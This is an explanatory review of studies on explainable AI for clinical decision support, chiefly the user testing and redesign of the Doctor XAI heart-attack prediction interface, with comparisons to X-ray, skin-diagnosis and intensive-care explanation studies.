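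Ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the final improvement. The effect of explanations varied widely between individuals. They reduced the error of two people by about seven days each but increased that of two others by more than four. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. An average over 41 healthcare workers could easily hide similar differences.

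### When the advice is wrong

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested the case that the heart-attack study left out. Here, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 images with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a heat map of the areas that influenced the finding, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation could be medically accurate even when the AI's finding was wrong, or full of errors when the finding was right.

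The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy across all the images, but it did when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people who saw only a written explanation were 7.3% less accurate than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2% less accurate than those who saw only the heat map. The worst case was wrong advice with a fairly accurate text, where people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

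When the AI's advice was correct but poorly explained, people did 6.6% better with written explanations than with heat maps, because they followed the advice anyway. An experiment that used only correct advice would have shown this as a benefit and missed the harm. Participants also preferred the text, and they thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although both versions used the same classifier.

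Explanations did help in some conditions. When good advice came with good explanations and bad advice with bad ones, people were 6.3% more accurate with text and a heat map together than with no explanation. A poor explanation can be useful because the reader can take it as a sign that something is wrong. Nobody has checked whether Doctor XAI's sentences provide such a sign. Its decision tree imitates Doctor AI whether or not Doctor AI is right, so there is no particular reason to expect its sentences to be worse when the prediction is worse.

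In a study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images with an AI's help. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% when it came with an explanation from a language model.

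The physicians coped better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the added explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did improve their calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched whether they were right. The universities involved describe the physicians' resistance a little differently. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* says wrong advice did not mislead clinicians, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a persuasive effect that is much weaker with clinical training but still present.

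This seems to conflict with the X-ray study, where medically trained people did rely too much on text. A likely reason is expertise in the task itself. Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited students and doctors who could read X-rays but were not radiologists. Similarly, the nurses who made up most of the heart-attack sample probably had little practice in forecasting heart attacks from diagnosis codes. If so, a well-written but mistaken explanation may mislead them too.

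The heart-attack test may even have underestimated the explanations' influence, because its participants always had to give an estimate before they saw the AI's answer. In the skin study, as HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports, people relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation before forming their own view. Staff on a busy ward could easily see the prediction before making their own estimate.

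## What did users ask for, and how did the interface change?

Users wanted a simpler screen, plain words instead of diagnosis codes, more facts about the patient and some idea of how often the AI was right. The redesign met the first two requests fairly well. It did little about the other two, mostly because they concerned the AI system as well as its screen. The team members then compared the old and new versions themselves, without clinicians.

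### The first interface

The first interface showed a patient's history as a chart of dots. Each column was a hospital visit and each row was a diagnosis, so a dot meant the patient had that diagnosis at that visit. The software sorted the rows by frequency, which made recurring conditions easy to spot. Users could read a description of any dot by hovering over it.

Dr.AI, the version without an explanation, showed every dot in grey and the prediction in red beside the chart. Dr.XAI, the version with an explanation, used blue dots for diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and yellow dots for diagnoses that the patient did not have but that would have changed it. The explanatory sentence appeared next to the chart, and when users pointed at part of it, black circles appeared around the matching dots.

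The yellow dots are probably the easiest part to misread. In the heart-attack example, a yellow dot would presumably have marked nerve damage from diabetes, and a nurse could conclude that it protects against heart attacks. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, describe a similar problem with an intensive care tool in Zurich. They considered letting clinicians change a patient's values to see how the risk score responded. But their model had learned only correlations, so clinicians might have mistaken a lower score for a lower risk.

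### What users wrote

Participants wrote down their general impression of each version, what they liked and disliked most, and how they would change the explanation. According to the 2023 article, almost all of them preferred the version with an explanation, but the article gives no count and lists no question in which participants chose between the two. In the 2022 paper by Panigutti and colleagues, 54% of the 28 participants left positive comments on the version with an explanation and 39% on the one without, a difference of about four people.

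Both accounts could be true, since people can want an explanation and still dislike the one they get. When users saw only the prediction, 54% asked for an explanation and the rest expressed no opinion. A 36-year-old nurse called that version "Too simple in fact." But 85% had no real difficulty with it, compared with 68% for the version with an explanation. A common problem there was working out how to interact with the explanation. "Almost all" therefore seems too strong.

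Many users complained about the amount of information. A 24-year-old doctor had expected the explanation to make the decision easier, but found it "a lengthy and arduous process". Others found the ICD-9 codes confusing or wanted to see only the codes relevant to heart disease.

Some participants doubted that they had received an explanation. "It is not an explanation, it just highlights the higher risk codes," one wrote. They wanted to know in ordinary language why the AI predicted a heart attack, and how likely it was as a percentage. A 51-year-old doctor pointed out that she had to give a number herself. Another participant said the ideal output would give the patient's percentage risk within a stated period, followed by suggested steps.

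Users also asked for information that the screen didn't have, such as test results, symptoms, age, weight, family history and the time between visits. Several wanted to know how reliable the AI was, and one complained of having no "success rate information". These requests are compatible with the complaints about overload, because the screen was full but lacked much of what a clinician would use to judge the risk of a heart attack.

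In a comment reported in the 2022 paper, a nurse suggested a use that the test did not cover. She wrote that doctors in her acute medical department were keen to send patients home, and that such a tool could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital. Nurses would then be using the explanation to persuade colleagues, which makes reliability more important.

Panigutti and colleagues were most surprised by users' fear of being replaced by AI, which they describe as the prevailing sentiment in comments on both versions. In 2022 they suggested it as another reason why explanations had not made people keener to use the system. For example, a 39-year-old nurse felt that AI took away the thinking and the prestige of all the study she had put in.

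Other examples fit less well. "Can be useful but does not replace human judgement" is about the tool's limits. Another nurse worried that people would take the AI's answer as fact, which is automation bias. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff and found similar concerns. Staff wanted to be able to overrule the AI, and some feared that less experienced colleagues would follow it without thinking. Many of the comments that Panigutti's team read as fear of replacement may have been about these concerns instead.

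### The redesign

The team rebuilt the interface around progressive disclosure, showing the essentials first and more detail only when the user asks. A doctor first sees a card for each patient in their care, with the patient's name and risk of a heart attack. Patients the AI classifies as high-risk are highlighted in yellow. A "Discover more" button opens the patient's basic demographics, and "Get the explanation" shows the explanation, a sentence that lists the relevant diseases and when doctors diagnosed them, without codes.

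From there, "Show symptoms" displays the relevant diagnoses as coloured dots in chronological order. The last step shows the full history, including the grey dots, and a code appears only when the mouse is over its dot. The old interface therefore remains as the end of the sequence. That first design had presented explanations in codes because the AI processed codes, and Panigutti and colleagues describe it as technocentric.

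| What users asked for | What the redesign offers |
|---|---|
| Less information at once | Detail only on request |
| Fewer ICD-9 codes | Codes only in the last view, under the mouse |
| More text | The sentence comes before the chart |
| A percentage | A heart-attack risk on each card |
| Only the codes relevant to heart disease | A view of the diagnoses relevant to the prediction |
| Symptoms, test results, age, weight, family history | Basic demographics |
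| Time between visits | No reported change |
| How reliable the AI is | No reported change |
| Suggested next steps | No reported change |

The team could meet the first few requests by rearranging what it already had, but most of the later ones needed information that the AI did not use or produce.

Showing clinical facts that the model does not use can also mislead users. In a Canadian study that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, an AI scored the severity of disease on chest X-rays. Physicians wrongly assumed that the AI had used the vital signs and laboratory values on the same screen. The new demographics page could cause the same confusion, because Doctor AI does not use a patient's age or sex.

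The team says it left out uncertainty because the AI in this study did not supply that information, and no change to the interface could create it. The team would ideally have every decision support system communicate how uncertain its advice is, but adds that explaining a prediction is a different task from explaining the uncertainty around it.

Doctor AI computes a score for each disease, and its final layer, a softmax, makes the scores for all diseases add up to 1. A score is therefore not the probability that the patient will receive that diagnosis. If a patient is almost certain to receive ten diagnoses, those ten share the total and each gets a low score. This supports the team's decision, but it also leaves unclear what the risk on the new patient cards represents, because the article does not explain how the team calculated it.

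The team's reason also addresses only uncertainty about one patient, not the request for a success rate, which is how often the AI's heart-attack predictions turn out to be right. The team knew the later diagnoses of the 8,739 patients it had set aside for testing, so it could have calculated that rate and shown it on the screen. The figure might have been rough, since the team's technical tests included only 33 predicted heart attacks, but it would have answered a question that users asked directly.

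The new order of screens could affect judgement too. Highlighting high-risk patients makes sense for deciding whom to see first, but doctors are then less likely to make their own estimate before seeing the prediction, as they had to in the user test. The explanation is also two clicks away, so a doctor in a hurry may act on the prediction without opening it.

### Comparison with design advice

Later reviews support much of the redesign. Van Dort and colleagues recommend showing high-level information with details on demand, using simple terms and giving risk as a whole-number percentage. Jung, Schuler and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of basic design recommendations for user-centered explanation interfaces*, summarised 64 recommendations from 47 articles. These include considering users' vocabulary and providing information on how well the AI performs. The redesign improved the wording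 but still lacks performance figures.

The 2026 review advises designers to avoid multi-page displays that slow decisions down, and narrative text for critical data. The redesign conflicts with both recommendations. A doctor using the new interface needs four steps to get from a patient's card to the full history. The text is less of a problem, since a single sentence is quick to read. Clinicians' preferences also vary. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* found that natural-language reasons might help communication, but that staff in intensive care and surgery favoured key information they could take in quickly.

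None of this advice has very strong evidence. Van Dort and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary, and their advice against narrative text comes from two studies. More than half of the recommendations that Jung and colleagues collected come from only one or two articles.

In half of the 16 hospital studies, participants wanted information they could act on. "What you want are modifiable things," one clinician said, adding that nobody can do anything about a history of hypertension. Doctor XAI explains its predictions entirely through past diagnoses, which is a bigger problem that rearranging the screens could not solve. A clinician can treat a disease that is still present but can't remove it from the record, and the explanations don't include what to do next.

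### How the team evaluated the redesign

Ten team members compared the two interfaces in a heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators judge a design against usability guidelines. They used seven of the ten guidelines by the usability expert Jakob Nielsen. They left out error prevention, recovery from errors, and help and documentation, because the prototype was too simple to allow errors and had no documentation.

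Panigutti and colleagues conclude that the new version is more usable. They list six of the remaining seven guidelines as points in its favour, though not all six are improvements. The visual style, for instance, had not changed, and the evaluators liked it in both versions. The clearest improvements were in organisation and ease of use. On the seventh guideline, flexibility, one evaluator had trouble finding the button that leads back to the top of the screen.

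This evaluation is useful for catching faults in a prototype but is weak evidence that the redesign works. The evaluators belonged to the team that made it and presumably knew which version was new. They also had no medical background, which the team says is why one of them found the terms too technical. Without that background, they could not judge whether the wording suits clinicians. For example, the "Show symptoms" button brings up diagnoses, a mistake a doctor would probably notice.

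Jung and colleagues recommend evaluating explanation interfaces with users, ideally with both subjective and objective measures and a control condition. Panigutti's team ran a test like this on the first interface but not on the second. The team acknowledges that healthcare professionals may need to assess the new version to learn how it affects trust and decisions.

### How far was this co-design?

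Users did little to shape the product, so the study is a weak example of co-design and is more accurately described as redesign based on user feedback. Participants used the system once, online, and typed answers to a few questions. The team decided what the answers meant and what to change, and the article does not report showing the revised interface to any participants.

*Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians* (Schor, Kallina and colleagues, 2024) cites the study as a case of co-design with medical professionals. A 2025 review by Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*, cites it and one other study as having shown that user involvement can help tools fit clinical workflows and improve adoption. Panigutti's team measured neither workflow fit nor adoption, only whether people intended to use the system.

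The team argues in its defence that this was only a first cycle, and that involving users revealed a technical requirement, a measure of uncertainty, that a later version could meet. That is a good argument for testing prototypes with users, but a weaker one for waiting until there is a prototype to consult them. Nurses can say that they want a percentage, or that the time between visits matters, without understanding decision trees. A few interviews at the start could have uncovered both requests while the team was still choosing and simplifying the AI. The original Doctor AI even predicts when the next visit will happen, but the team dropped that task.

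However, projects often involve users late. Of the 11 hospital projects in the 2025 review, only four involved users before designing or choosing the model and again at several later stages. Two of those four consulted just two people in the early phase.

The Zurich project went further than Panigutti's. Over about a year, Bienefeld and colleagues surveyed 95 doctors and nurses, held a focus group with three clinicians and three developers, and conducted 11 interviews, using the results in the design throughout. Their tool predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the brain that can follow a bleed. The clinicians worked in the unit the team was building it for, so they could judge it against patients and routines they knew.

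Developers and clinicians wanted different things from an explanation, which a short questionnaire might not have revealed. The developers wanted to show how the model worked, so they displayed Shapley values, the scores that SHAP gives each input. "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician," one doctor said. The clinicians wanted to know whether a prediction made sense for the patient, which meant checking it against scans, treatments and their own examination. Developers also hoped the model would discover new patterns, but clinicians were wary of any factor that medical research had not already established.

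Even so, most of the 112 participants in Zurich only filled in a survey, and the 2025 review does not count the project among those that involved users before design began. Closer contact did not solve every problem either. Clinicians wanted to see the tool's results alongside the rest of the patient's record, but the hospital's closed record system prevented full integration.

Schor and colleagues involved clinicians at a more basic level, by having them organise published design recommendations. They worked with 15 gynaecologists in the Netherlands and the UK, using an AI model for finding ovarian cancer on CT scans as their example. In a workshop, ten of the gynaecologists sorted 28 recommendations into categories of their own and arranged the categories on a map. The other five and one of the ten then discussed and edited the map in interviews.

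The gynaecologists cared more about getting information before a hospital introduces a tool than about explanations of individual outputs. They wanted to know why they should use it, what help to expect and whether it benefits patients. Two of the four workshop teams put 11 of the recommendations in a "less relevant" category. Users in Panigutti's study asked for success rates, which suggests that they also wanted to know whether the AI deserved attention, as well as how it had reached a single prediction.

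However, the gynaecologists produced a map of information needs, not a working interface. Most had little experience of AI, and they might want different things after using a tool for a month. Testing a prototype, as Panigutti's team did, can show how people react to a particular screen, which a workshop about a hypothetical tool cannot. A workshop followed by a prototype test would work well.

### Was there a second cycle?

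The group does not seem to have published a second round of testing with clinicians. Gezici, Metta and colleagues (2024), including four members of the original team, still list Doctor XAI as a current project in *XAI in Healthcare*. They plan to refine and extend it with large language models, but they report no new user test and do not say what the language models would do.

A language model could turn the stiff rule-based sentence into the plain explanation users asked for. It could also make a wrong prediction more persuasive, as written explanations did in the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues.

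Other projects in the same abstract involve clinicians more directly. For a system that predicts diabetes and survival after a liver transplant, the researchers are working with the hospital doctors who collected the data on 1,468 patients. Doctors who collect the data can influence what information the AI has about a patient, unlike the participants in the Doctor XAI study.
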